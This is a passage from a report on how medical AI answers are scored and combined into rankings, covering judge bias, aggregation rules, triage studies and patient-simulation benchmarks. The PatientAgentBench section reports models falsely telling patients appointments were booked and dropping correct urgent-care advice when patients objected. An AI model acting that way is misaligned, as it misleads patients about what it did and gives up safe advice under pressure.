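| One per call, with DimCheck | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.139 |

Separate calls helped Qwen clearly, made little difference to Llama and made Gemma slightly worse. Separate calls may stop a judge from copying its earlier scores, but the judge still reads the same text each time and can form the same impression. They also cost more. With six calls per answer, scoring the 27,511 answers in the GlobalHealthAtlas test set would take about 165,000 calls for each model under test.

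Telling a judge to ignore the other dimensions had almost no effect. Li and Chaturvedi's DimCheck instead edits the judge's written explanation to remove remarks that concern only another dimension, then prompts for a new score based on what is left. This lowered the gap by 10% to 15% compared with ordinary separate calls, with little change in accuracy. With six dimensions, the method could take 42 calls per answer.

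**Single criteria.** A grader deciding whether an answer "states the maximum daily dose" is less able to rely on a general impression than one rating accuracy from 1 to 10. The evidence is mixed here too. When Li and Chaturvedi replaced scales with sets of yes-or-no questions, the gap shrank on news summaries and grew on conversations for all three models. Those questions were fairly general, so the result may not apply to criteria physicians write for a particular medical question.

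If physicians score accuracy and patients score clarity, one person's impression can't affect both scores. This also matches the scoring to each group's abilities, but it takes more work to organise. Averaging several judges on every dimension is a weaker substitute because it can't remove a halo effect that all the judges share. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges helped little.

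When two scores remain highly correlated after these changes, it makes sense to merge them if edits to one quality always change both scores and nobody can describe an answer that deserves a high score on one and a low score on the other. If edits can change the scores separately, it is usually worth keeping both, even with a corrected correlation of 0.89. Accuracy and completeness could be that closely correlated across a thousand answers even if ten of them covered every point in the reference but gave a dangerous dose.

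## Combining the dimensions into a result

Suppose an answer contains a dangerous dose but is otherwise excellent. On the GlobalHealthAtlas scales, it gets 2 for accuracy and, if the grader scores each dimension independently, 9 on each of the other five. Its mean is 7.8, which is higher than the best model's average on the benchmark. If the grader had also given it 2 for both reasoning and consensus, the mean would have been 5.5. A single serious fault therefore lowers an unweighted mean less when the dimensions are kept separate.

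A mean is a compensatory score, because a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. A threshold score gives no credit until an answer or a model reaches a minimum. Evaluators can also weight the dimensions, subtract points for dangerous content, or publish the score for each dimension without a total.

The method of combining the dimensions can decide which model ranks first. Suppose Model A scores 7 for accuracy and 9 each for reasoning, completeness and clarity, and 6 in every 100 of its answers are dangerous. Model B scores 9 for accuracy, 8 for reasoning, 7 for completeness and 8 for clarity, and 1 in every 100 of its answers is dangerous.

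| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 8.5 | 8.0 | A |
| Accuracy counts three times | 8.0 | 8.3 | B |
| Mean, with at least 7.5 required for accuracy | fails | 8.0 | B |
| Mean, with at least 7.5 required for completeness | 8.5 | fails | A |
| Mean, minus 0.2 for each dangerous answer per 100 | 7.3 | 7.8 | B |

Every one of these rules sounds reasonable, so someone who has already seen the scores can pick the winner by picking the rule.

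### Weights, minimums and penalties

Publishing only the separate scores avoids the problem and is often enough for a hospital comparing two products for one purpose. But with twenty models and six dimensions, many readers will average each model's scores themselves, which gives every dimension the same weight without any argument for doing so.

Dimensions with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the ranking. If every model scores between 8.9 and 9.1 for clarity but between 4 and 8 for completeness, completeness will decide almost the whole ranking. An evaluator can check for this by comparing how much the models' scores vary on each dimension before combining them.

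Some evaluators base the weights on how people will use the models. Artificial Analysis weights each capability in its *Healthcare & Medical Index* by how often it appears across common healthcare tasks, and gives 25% of the total weight to medical and health knowledge. This makes sense for estimating how useful a model would be over an ordinary week, but less sense for judging safety, because mistakes on a rare task, such as recognising an overdose, may do the most damage.

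A high pass mark doesn't stop a weighted total from hiding a complete failure. Yan and colleagues used such a total, with a cut-off of 4.5 out of 5, to filter the questions for GlobalHealthAtlas. For single-choice items, the formula was:

total = 0.45 × question quality + 0.25 × answer quality + 0.20 × relevance to the source + 0.10 × overall consistency

An item with three perfect scores and a 0 for consistency gets exactly 4.5, so it passes. The team also used a few vetoes, which set an item's overall score to 0 if it was off topic, in the wrong language or missing material. A veto works whatever the weights are, so it is better for faults that high scores elsewhere shouldn't offset. When the team scored the models' answers, it combined the dimensions with a plain mean, without weights or vetoes.

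A minimum score can apply to a model's average or to each answer. A model that scores 10 for accuracy on nine answers and 0 on the tenth averages 9, which would meet almost any minimum for the average. If the minimum applies to each answer, the result is the share of answers that meet it, here 90%, so the result still shows the failure.

The strictest version requires an answer to pass every check. PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents on tasks in electronic health records, has 100 cases with a total of 670 checkpoints, and an agent completes a case only if it passes all of that case's checkpoints. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reruns medical benchmarks and combines their results, tested current models on PhysicianBench. The ten models that ranked highest in the project's overall index passed 86% of the checkpoints between them but completed only 50% of the cases.

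The rule also changes the order of the models. Of those ten, two show this best:

| | Checkpoints passed | Cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 578 of 670 (86%) | 40 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 538 of 670 (80%) | 41 |

Kimi failed 40 more checkpoints than GPT-6.1 Sol, but its failures were concentrated in fewer cases. GPT-6.1 Sol is therefore clearly ahead with partial credit, while Kimi is just ahead under the strict rule, which fails a case for any missed checkpoint. The strict rule suits a task like ordering a drug, where one wrong step can spoil the rest. It is usually too harsh for a page of advice, because missing one minor point would count the same as missing everything.

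Subtracting points for dangerous content is still compensatory, because points earned elsewhere can offset the penalty. If an answer can earn 25 points and loses 10 for a harmful recommendation, one that gets everything else right scores 15/25, or 0.60. That may well be higher than the score of a cautious answer that harms nobody.

### The GlobalHealthAtlas ranking

On the plain mean, Yan and colleagues' own fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, came third. The ranking looks different when the two question types are separate:

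| Model | Overall | Single-choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 7.33 | 8.48 | 6.15 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.93 | 7.91 | 5.92 |
| The team's model | 6.62 | 8.06 | 5.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.37 | 7.14 | 5.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.34 | 7.31 | 5.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.28 | 6.63 | 5.91 |

Among these models, the team's model ranked second on single-choice questions, behind GLM-4.7, but last on written answers. Three models that ranked below it overall, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, also scored higher on written answers, so it would rank ninth at best on those alone.

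About half of the test questions are single-choice, so they carry about half the weight in the total. This proportion comes from how the team built the dataset, not from how often people asking health questions offer a list of options. The third place of the team's model depends on it. The model is 1.44 points ahead of Gemini on single-choice questions and 0.77 behind on written ones, so the two would tie if 35% of the questions were single-choice. It would tie with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 32%. If a quarter of the questions were single-choice, both would overtake it.

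The fine-tuning shows the same imbalance. It raised the base model's score by 1.08 points on single-choice questions and by 0.29 on written ones, so most of the overall gain came from the single-choice questions. The paper presents the model's third place as evidence that good public-health data can make up for small size. That is a fair reading of the single-choice results, but the overall rank is misleading for an agency that wants a model to write advice.

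The mean also includes the automatic zero for missing reasoning. The paper doesn't give an average for each dimension, so readers can't recalculate the ranking with their own weights.

### ClinConsensus and its threshold

Zheng and colleagues object to averaging scores because an answer can earn credit for scattered points while omitting the important ones. In ClinConsensus, their Chinese benchmark, an answer gets no credit until it meets 10 of the 30 criteria for its case.

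The threshold comes from the physicians' answers to 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians graded these answers, which met an average of 10.19 criteria, and the team rounded that to ten. Examiners set some medical pass marks in a similar way, from the performance of a reference group. But the median number of criteria met was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. Zheng and colleagues call the threshold an anchor for comparing models, not a universal safety limit.

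An answer that meets nine criteria or fewer gets no credit. Above that, the formula is:

credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

The model's score is its average credit over all cases, multiplied by 100. An answer that meets 10 criteria contributes 4.8, one that meets 15 contributes 28.6, and one that meets all 30 contributes 100.

The team tested eleven models from around the start of 2026. The models met between 39.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 52.1% (GPT-5.2) of the criteria, and their threshold scores ranged from 17.8 to 32.9. These results are low partly because the team had removed cases on which three earlier models scored above 50%.

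#### Why the scores fall

Every model's threshold score was about 19 to 22 points below its share of criteria met, mostly because the two scales start in different places. Meeting ten criteria gives a share of 33% but a threshold score of 4.8. If a model met exactly 15 criteria in every case, all its answers would pass, yet its share would be 50% and its threshold score 28.6, a gap of 21.4 points. The gap therefore isn't evidence for Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that many answers pick up isolated criteria without reaching ten, although many answers did fall short.

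Giving failed answers a zero actually raises the score for a given average. Without the floor at zero, an answer that met five criteria would get (5 − 9)/21, or −19 on the 100-point scale, and would drag the average down. With the floor, it costs less. Here is what happens to two models that each answer two cases:

| Criteria met | Average met | Threshold score | Answers reaching ten |
|---|---|---|---|
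| 15 and 15 | 50% | 28.6 | 100% |
| 5 and 25 | 50% | 38.1 | 50% |

The erratic model scores almost ten points higher, although one of its two patients gets a poor answer. Most people would expect a minimum to penalize inconsistency. The effect is smaller in the real results. If GPT-5.2 had met the same number of criteria in every case, it would have scored 31.6 instead of 32.9. Grok would have scored 13.7 instead of 17.8, so the formula raised the score of the weaker and less reliable model more.

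A simple remedy is to publish the average alongside the share of answers that reach the threshold, which is in the last column of the table. A weakness of that share is that it treats an answer with ten criteria the same as one with 30, but the two figures together are hard to misread.

The threshold score also ranked the eleven models in the same order as the plain share of criteria met, so the extra formula didn't help in choosing between them. Moving the threshold anywhere from 6 to 16 barely changed the order.

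#### Which ten criteria?

An answer can pass the threshold by meeting any ten criteria, because they all count equally. One published case involves a 62-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure who had chest pain and sweating at night, possible signs of a heart attack. Some criteria require the answer to treat this as an emergency and urge him to get help. Others require follow-up advice, warnings about prescription drugs and an explanation of what the treatment is for. An answer could meet 15 of these other criteria and score 28.6 without telling him to go to hospital. If an answer told him to call an ambulance and met eight more criteria, it would score zero because it met only nine in total.

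Zheng and colleagues checked whether models were passing on general criteria alone, meaning those that recur across cases, such as disclaimers and clear communication. Models met 60.2% of these criteria but only 38.8% of those specific to a case. In about half the cases, an answer could reach ten on general criteria alone, but only about 1% of passing answers had no case-specific content. Passing answers could still have missed the vital point, and the team leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

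#### Whose standard is it?

Physicians graded the answers that set the threshold, but GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers, and it was much stricter. On the same 82,500 decisions, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. If that ratio held for every answer, one that physicians credited with ten criteria would get about seven from GPT-5.1 and score zero. The team deliberately chose the stricter grader to keep the scores conservative, but this means a model has to do better than the physicians did to reach the physicians' threshold.

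The threshold is most useful for finding cases that every model fails. In 160 of the 2,500 cases, none of the eleven models reached ten criteria. One of these cases involved a cancer patient with suspected lung inflammation from an immunotherapy drug. The models met 27.6% of its criteria on average, which isn't alarming compared with their usual scores, but all of them omitted the same specialist tests and the steps for managing the drug's side effects. A team that wants to improve a model could learn more from those 160 cases than from the total.

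### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, gives dangerous advice negative points rather than requiring a minimum score. *InclusionMed* used it instead of the original HealthBench, on which eight models of very different strengths had scored too close together to be worth ranking.

OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reports that the clinicians came from 50 countries and that the tasks include consultations, documentation, medical research and deliberate attempts to make a model fail. The points for each task add up as in the original HealthBench.

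A negative score on a single task counts in full, and only a negative final average is raised to zero. Suppose a model scores 0.8, 0.7 and −0.6 on three tasks. Its average is 0.30, but it would be 0.50 if the evaluator first raised the −0.6 to zero. The two good answers still outweigh the harmful one, so a reader can't tell from the 0.30 that one answer was dangerous.

#### The adjustment for length

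A longer answer tends to meet more criteria, so the benchmark adjusts each score for the length of the response before averaging. Suppose, hypothetically, that the adjustment subtracts one point for every 1,000 characters above 2,000. A 2,000-character answer that scores 50 would stay at 50, but a 7,000-character answer that scores 54 would lose five points and end at 49, below the shorter answer.

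*InclusionMed* gives results with and without the length adjustment, though for different groupings. Without the adjustment, Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on criteria for completeness (84.2% against 73.9%) and medical accuracy (77.4% against 75.6%). With it, GPT-6 Astra was ahead on all six kinds of medical task. The two sets of figures also differ in how they use the points, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. They do suggest that when an evaluator publishes only one set, the choice of which one may decide the ranking.

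An adjustment based on length alone can't distinguish padding from a warning that takes three sentences to explain. The adjustment makes sense for ranking models that people will use for the same job, but the unadjusted score is better for finding out what an answer omitted.

#### Current scores

OpenAI's published baselines were 43.7 for physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that the physicians had unlimited time and could use the web. As in ClinConsensus, the physicians' score may be low partly because they write briefly.

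By November 2026 the best scores were higher. These are *InclusionMed*'s length-adjusted results for four of the leading models, by the main skill that each task requires:

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 61.4 |
| Medical understanding | 63.7 | 62.7 | 60.4 | 59.5 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 62.4 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 58.7 |
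| Clinical decisions | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 51.2 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 21.0 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 42.6 |

GPT-6 Astra's overall score must be about 63 to 65, given how many tasks fall into each group. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the same or slightly lower. The grader was GPT-5.4, so some of OpenAI's lead could come from grader bias toward its own model family.

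The rows are kinds of task, not dimensions of one answer, but they show how much a total can hide. DeepSeek was only 4 points behind GPT-6 Astra on medical understanding but more than 40 behind on safety and ethics. A hospital that looked only at the total would see a weaker, cheaper model and have no reason to suspect that most of the weakness was in safety and ethics, where the hospital could least tolerate it.

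#### How much the settings matter

Cruz and Rey-Blanco, of the company TietAI, tested their own system on the benchmark and found that its scores depended heavily on the test set-up. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the clinician asks a follow-up question. A standard testing program passed on only the last message, so the system could receive a request to put the permitted foods in a table without the earlier message that named the diet. Passing on the whole conversation raised one version's score from 52.2 to 58.5 with no change to the system. The final version's score also depended on the grader, at 62.7 with GPT-5.4 and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

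They report that their system beat ChatGPT for Clinicians by 3.7 points. They estimate a standard error of about 2.3 points, which makes the 95% margin about 4.5, and accept that the lead isn't decisive. The scoring formula in their paper also has no adjustment for length, so their 62.7 may not be comparable with OpenAI's 59.0. They chose which specialties to improve by looking at where earlier versions had lost points on the same 525 tasks, so their system will probably do less well on new ones.

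OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test, according to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### A reporting template

A report that avoids these problems can fit on one page. This one is for an invented model that answered 300 questions from patients:

| Entry | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Severe failures | 4 of 300 answers, 1.3% (0.5–3.4%): one wrong dose, three missing warnings |
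| Accuracy, 0–10 | 8.1 (7.9–8.3) |
| Essential points covered | 71% (68–74%) |
| Reasoning, 0–10 | 7.4 (7.2–7.6); 41 answers showed no reasoning |
| Agreement with current guidance | 151 of 180 answers, 84% (78–89%); not applicable to 120 |
| Clear to patients, 0–10 | 7.9 (7.6–8.2) |
| Average length | 1,450 characters |
| Combining rule | reject the model if the upper limit for severe failures is above 3%; rank the rest by essential points covered |
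| Rule fixed on | a date before the first answer |
| Set-up | versions of the model, rubric and grader; full prompts; whether the model saw earlier messages |

The result should begin with the number of answers that contain a severe failure, because an average could hide them. An answer with five severe faults should count once, so that it isn't mistaken for five dangerous answers. The rubric should define "severe" and give examples.

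Under this rule the model is rejected. Its observed rate of severe failures is only 1.3%, but 300 answers can't rule out a true rate of 3.4%. The evaluator can test more questions, provided the rule says so in advance. Small tests are weak evidence of safety even when nothing goes wrong. With no severe failures in 50 answers, the true rate could still be about 6%, and with none in 300 it could be about 1%. (A quick estimate of this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of answers.)

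For the other scores, the evaluator can calculate intervals by drawing many random samples of the questions, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the result varies. Each draw should take a whole question with all its criteria, because treating 30 criteria from one answer as 30 independent results would make the intervals much too narrow. When two models have answered the same questions, the evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between them, using the difference on each question. The models' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is reliable, because some questions are hard for both models.

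The rule also has to cover missing scores, entries marked "not applicable" and ties. If it uses weights, someone should write down the reason for each, even if the reason is only that a panel voted for it.

Finally, the evaluator should recalculate the ranking under a few other reasonable rules. *InclusionMed* suggests varying the weights and leaving out one component at a time. It hasn't yet done this for its own index, where the top three models are within 0.2 points of one another and each leads on a different measure or in a different role. If a small change in the weights puts another model first, the evaluator should report the models as tied overall, and the reader should choose by the dimension that matters most for the job.

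## Checking the scores against harm and real use

Good scores on these dimensions are only indirect evidence that people who use the answers will do better. A grader reads a finished answer to a question someone else wrote, whereas a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, find the advice in the reply and act on it. A clinician may ignore the answer, and a health agency may copy a sentence of it into a leaflet for thousands of people.

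### Members of the public with a language model

Bean and colleagues tested this directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomized study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios and decided the correct answers. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

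| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group, which was in fact more likely to name a relevant condition.

Both the participants' messages and the models' replies caused problems. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the information. The models still named a relevant condition in roughly 65% to 73% of conversations, but they usually named wrong ones too, and participants often chose a wrong one or none at all. Replies also varied with small changes in wording. Two people described the same bleed around the brain in similar terms, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

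Accuracy therefore fell by between 20 and 30 percentage points because the models had less information, and by at least 30 more between the model's reply and the participant's answer. Scoring replies with a rubric can detect the first loss if the test questions are as incomplete as real ones, but it can't detect the second, because the replies already contained the right condition.

The participants were healthy people acting out a script, whereas someone with a real headache knows how bad it is. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones. The team didn't score the replies on separate dimensions, but they found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted the participants' results.

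### ChatGPT Health and the urgency of care

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of its chatbot, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judged the urgency of patients' symptoms (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who said the symptoms were nothing serious. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now.

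The model did well on cases of intermediate urgency, where 93.0% of its responses were right for patients who could wait weeks and 76.9% for those who needed a doctor within two days. It did badly on the most and least urgent cases. In 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), it recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of 128 responses about patients who could stay at home (64.8%), it sent them to a doctor, though never to an emergency department.

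Some of the explanations had clear faults that a reasoning score should reflect. For an asthma patient, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The study also found a fault outside the written answer, which a grader who receives only the text would miss. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message also contained normal laboratory results.

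OpenAI objected to the design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people had access, and that it was still improving safety before a wider release. (Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the product had reached millions of users.)

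The objection is partly valid, because the test prompt told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. But Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing the study by Bean and colleagues, argue that results would be worse in real use because patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Follow-up questions could recover some of the missing symptoms. To show that they do, OpenAI would need to publish results from real conversations.

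#### How much the answer format matters

The 51.6% also rests on only 64 responses to four vignettes about two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health never recommended care that was not urgent enough.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models and changed only how the question was worded and how the model had to answer:

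| Wording and answer | Right, all 60 vignettes | Too little urgency, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the rate of missed emergencies tripled. Every free-text answer scored as a miss was classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, the level below emergency. The scale had no level for same-day care, so LLM judges had to put answers such as "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your glucose is high" in that level. About 60% of the free-text answers made the urgent step depend on something the patient still had to check.

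The format can also have the opposite effect. On an asthma case that the same team wrote, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 lettered-choice answers. The team can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it, because each format produced new answers. The physician who audited the judges also didn't think the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once. An evaluator who publishes a single rate of missed emergencies should at least say which format produced it and add a level for same-day care.

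#### Other tests from 2026

Missed emergencies were rarer in a psychiatric test by Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. The chatbots recommended too little urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, with a wide interval of 1.8% to 15.9%), and 97% of all their wrong answers were too urgent. They reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, so a score for expressing uncertainty would have revealed a fault that an overall accuracy score does not show.

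The test was easier than real use because a typical message ran to 564 words and included every fact needed for the decision, which few people in a crisis would manage. The standard was also uncertain, since two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time.

Results also differ between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

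*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* shows a useful way to judge such a figure. The study required in advance that the upper limit of the 95% interval for missed urgent cases be below 5%. The assistant missed 28 of 406 (6.9%, interval 4.6% to 9.8%), so it failed that test, but it passed the limit for excessive urgency.

### Questions from Rwandan health workers

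Community health workers with limited training provide much of the frontline care in Rwanda. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 of these workers to record clinical questions in Kinyarwanda. Local general practitioners and senior nurses answered the questions, and so did five models.

Six senior doctors then graded the answers to 506 questions from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, which the team adapted from the Med-PaLM 2 rubric. The dimensions included consensus, reasoning, omissions and harm, as well as clear communication, understanding of the local context and demographic bias.

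On the questions in English, Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and the medical model Meditron-70B 3.99. All five scored higher than the local clinicians on every dimension. Gemini-2-Flash scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners.

The results were similar for the 105 questions in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's output was unusable, but the other four models scored an average of only 0.15 points lower than in English and still beat the clinicians. This is encouraging for a language with little text online, although according to another part of the paper, DeepSeek couldn't work natively in Kinyarwanda.

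Brevity again seems to explain much of the gap between the clinicians' scores and the models'. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for avoiding omissions, and Rutunda and colleagues think the graders preferred the models' longer, more structured answers. No health workers graded the answers, and they may prefer just a few sentences on a home visit.

The questions were also cleaner than real ones. The team had trained the health workers to describe a case fully, and nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings (21%), some because they lacked information a clinician would need. In ordinary use, the model would also have to deal with questions like the rejected ones.

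The scores don't show how often graders disagree when they work alone, because each pair discussed any difference of more than one point, and the team dropped 18 questions on which a pair couldn't agree. The team didn't assess the models' chains of thought or test follow-up questions. It also didn't test whether health workers would follow the advice or whether patients would recover sooner. Rutunda and colleagues say field studies are under way.

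### Qualities that appear only over a conversation

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) shows a reply from ChatGPT-5.5 to the message "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply starts with self-care, moves on to a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and ends with several questions. It would score well on completeness, but the right next step was to ask a few questions, and a dizzy person might not read as far as the questions at the end.

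CARE-Bench presents each patient's story in up to three messages and checks what the model recommends after each one. Eleven models answered 269 such messages. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of cases, even when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on action. More often they recommended care too soon. The patient's next message follows a fixed script whatever the model asks, so the benchmark measures whether a model asks questions but not how good they are.

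Amazon's PatientAgentBench goes further, with whole conversations. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, gave ten models access to an imitation clinic system that could book appointments, request prescriptions and send messages. Another language model played the patient, for up to 15 turns. Two LLM judges scored 1,200 conversations per model on six dimensions from 1 to 5, and an average of 3 was a pass. These are the pass rates on four of the dimensions:

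| Model | Task completion | Clinical safety | Workflow accuracy | Triage quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 94% | 95% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 56% | 58% | 32% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did what patients asked in almost every conversation, but usually without checking whether they needed something else. In a typical failure, a patient who takes several drugs and has new symptoms requests a refill, and the model orders it without checking how the patient is. Each of its messages could still be accurate, clear and complete as an answer to the request.

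Graders also need the whole record to catch other faults. The weakest models sometimes withdrew correct advice to seek urgent care when the patient objected. Qwen3-Next-80B often told patients that it had booked an appointment when it had not, which a grader can detect only by checking the log of the model's actions. Even some Claude models told patients an appointment was on July 2 when the system had booked July 3. GPT-5.5's triage score varied by 0.79 points between patient personality types, and models generally did worst with sceptical, stoical or terse patients.

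The pass rates call for some caution. The two judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also came first and second overall. A conversation that gave a dimension little to test got a 4 by default, so some safety passes involved no real danger. When licensed clinicians scored 75 of the conversations, the judges' scores were within one point of theirs 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the dimension. The judges scored clinical safety an average of 0.95 points lower than the clinicians did, which can turn a clinician's pass into a fail.

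The largest uncertainty is how well simulated patients represent real ones. Clinicians rated the conversations 4.78 out of 5 for realism, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients didn't predict how real people would fare. When PatientAgentBench shows that a model failed to ask a question, it remains unclear whether a real person would have given a useful answer.

### The missing link to outcomes

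No published study appears to have scored answers on separate dimensions and then tested whether those scores predict readers' decisions or patient outcomes. Bean and colleagues measured decisions without scoring the dimensions, and Rutunda and colleagues did the reverse. NOHARM scores potential harm but does not measure patient outcomes.

Records of what people do after getting advice are scarce. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 53% of patients classed as emergencies by a tool did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to go, but a tool with a perfect triage score wouldn't have helped those who did. None of the studies in the review reported a serious injury caused by a tool, though small studies would rarely detect one.

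The benchmarks also lean towards professionals' needs. *InclusionMed* screened 388 candidate benchmarks for its index, kept four and added one of its own. None of the five mainly represents the needs of patients and the public.

### What official bodies ask for

Official documents call for evidence from use but don't prescribe dimensions for scoring answers. WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models calls for independent audits after developers deploy a model on a large scale, with published results broken down by type of user, such as by age or disability. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence revised its evidence framework for digital health products in 2022. For products that help diagnose or treat people, the framework calls for a study of effectiveness in a relevant setting, signs that the benefits appear in practice, and a plan to monitor performance.

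Since 2016, US law has exempted certain decision-support software from medical-device rules if its users are professionals who can check the basis of each recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients. But whether a chatbot counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for, so a company that says its product isn't for diagnosis or treatment may not have to supply clinical evidence. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people use these products to judge how urgently they need care despite such disclaimers, and they suggest safety testing before release, as for medical devices.

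A dimension score can support an application or an audit under any of these rules, mainly by showing which faults the developer looked for.

### Which dimension would have caught each failure

| Failure | Where it would show up |
|---|---|
| Asthma patient told to wait a day or two | consensus alignment, if the guidance is clear; a separate score for harm |
| Warning sign noticed and then dismissed | reasoning |
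| High confidence in a missed emergency | a score for uncertainty |
| Next step buried in a long reply | suitability for the reader; completeness might reward it |
| Advice given before asking a necessary question | completeness, if a criterion requires the question |
| Appointment claimed but never booked | accuracy, if the grader sees the log of actions |
| Correct advice withdrawn when the patient objects | consensus alignment, if the grader sees the whole conversation |
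| Crisis banner that disappears when laboratory results are added | none for a single answer; the evaluator has to compare versions and see the whole screen |
| Patient never mentions the important symptom | none, unless the test includes incomplete questions |
| Patient reads the right condition and chooses another | none |
| Patient understands the advice and doesn't follow it | none |

An evaluator has to observe readers to find out whether they choose wrongly. A small version of this test can reuse the edited answers from the check on whether the dimensions are distinct. The evaluator randomly assigns about 100 people like the intended readers to each version and asks what they would do next. If deleting a warning lowers the completeness score by three points and the share of people who choose the safe action falls from 80% to 50%, the score measures something that matters to readers.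 If the share stays at 50% with or without the warning, a clearer layout would probably help more than another scoring criterion.
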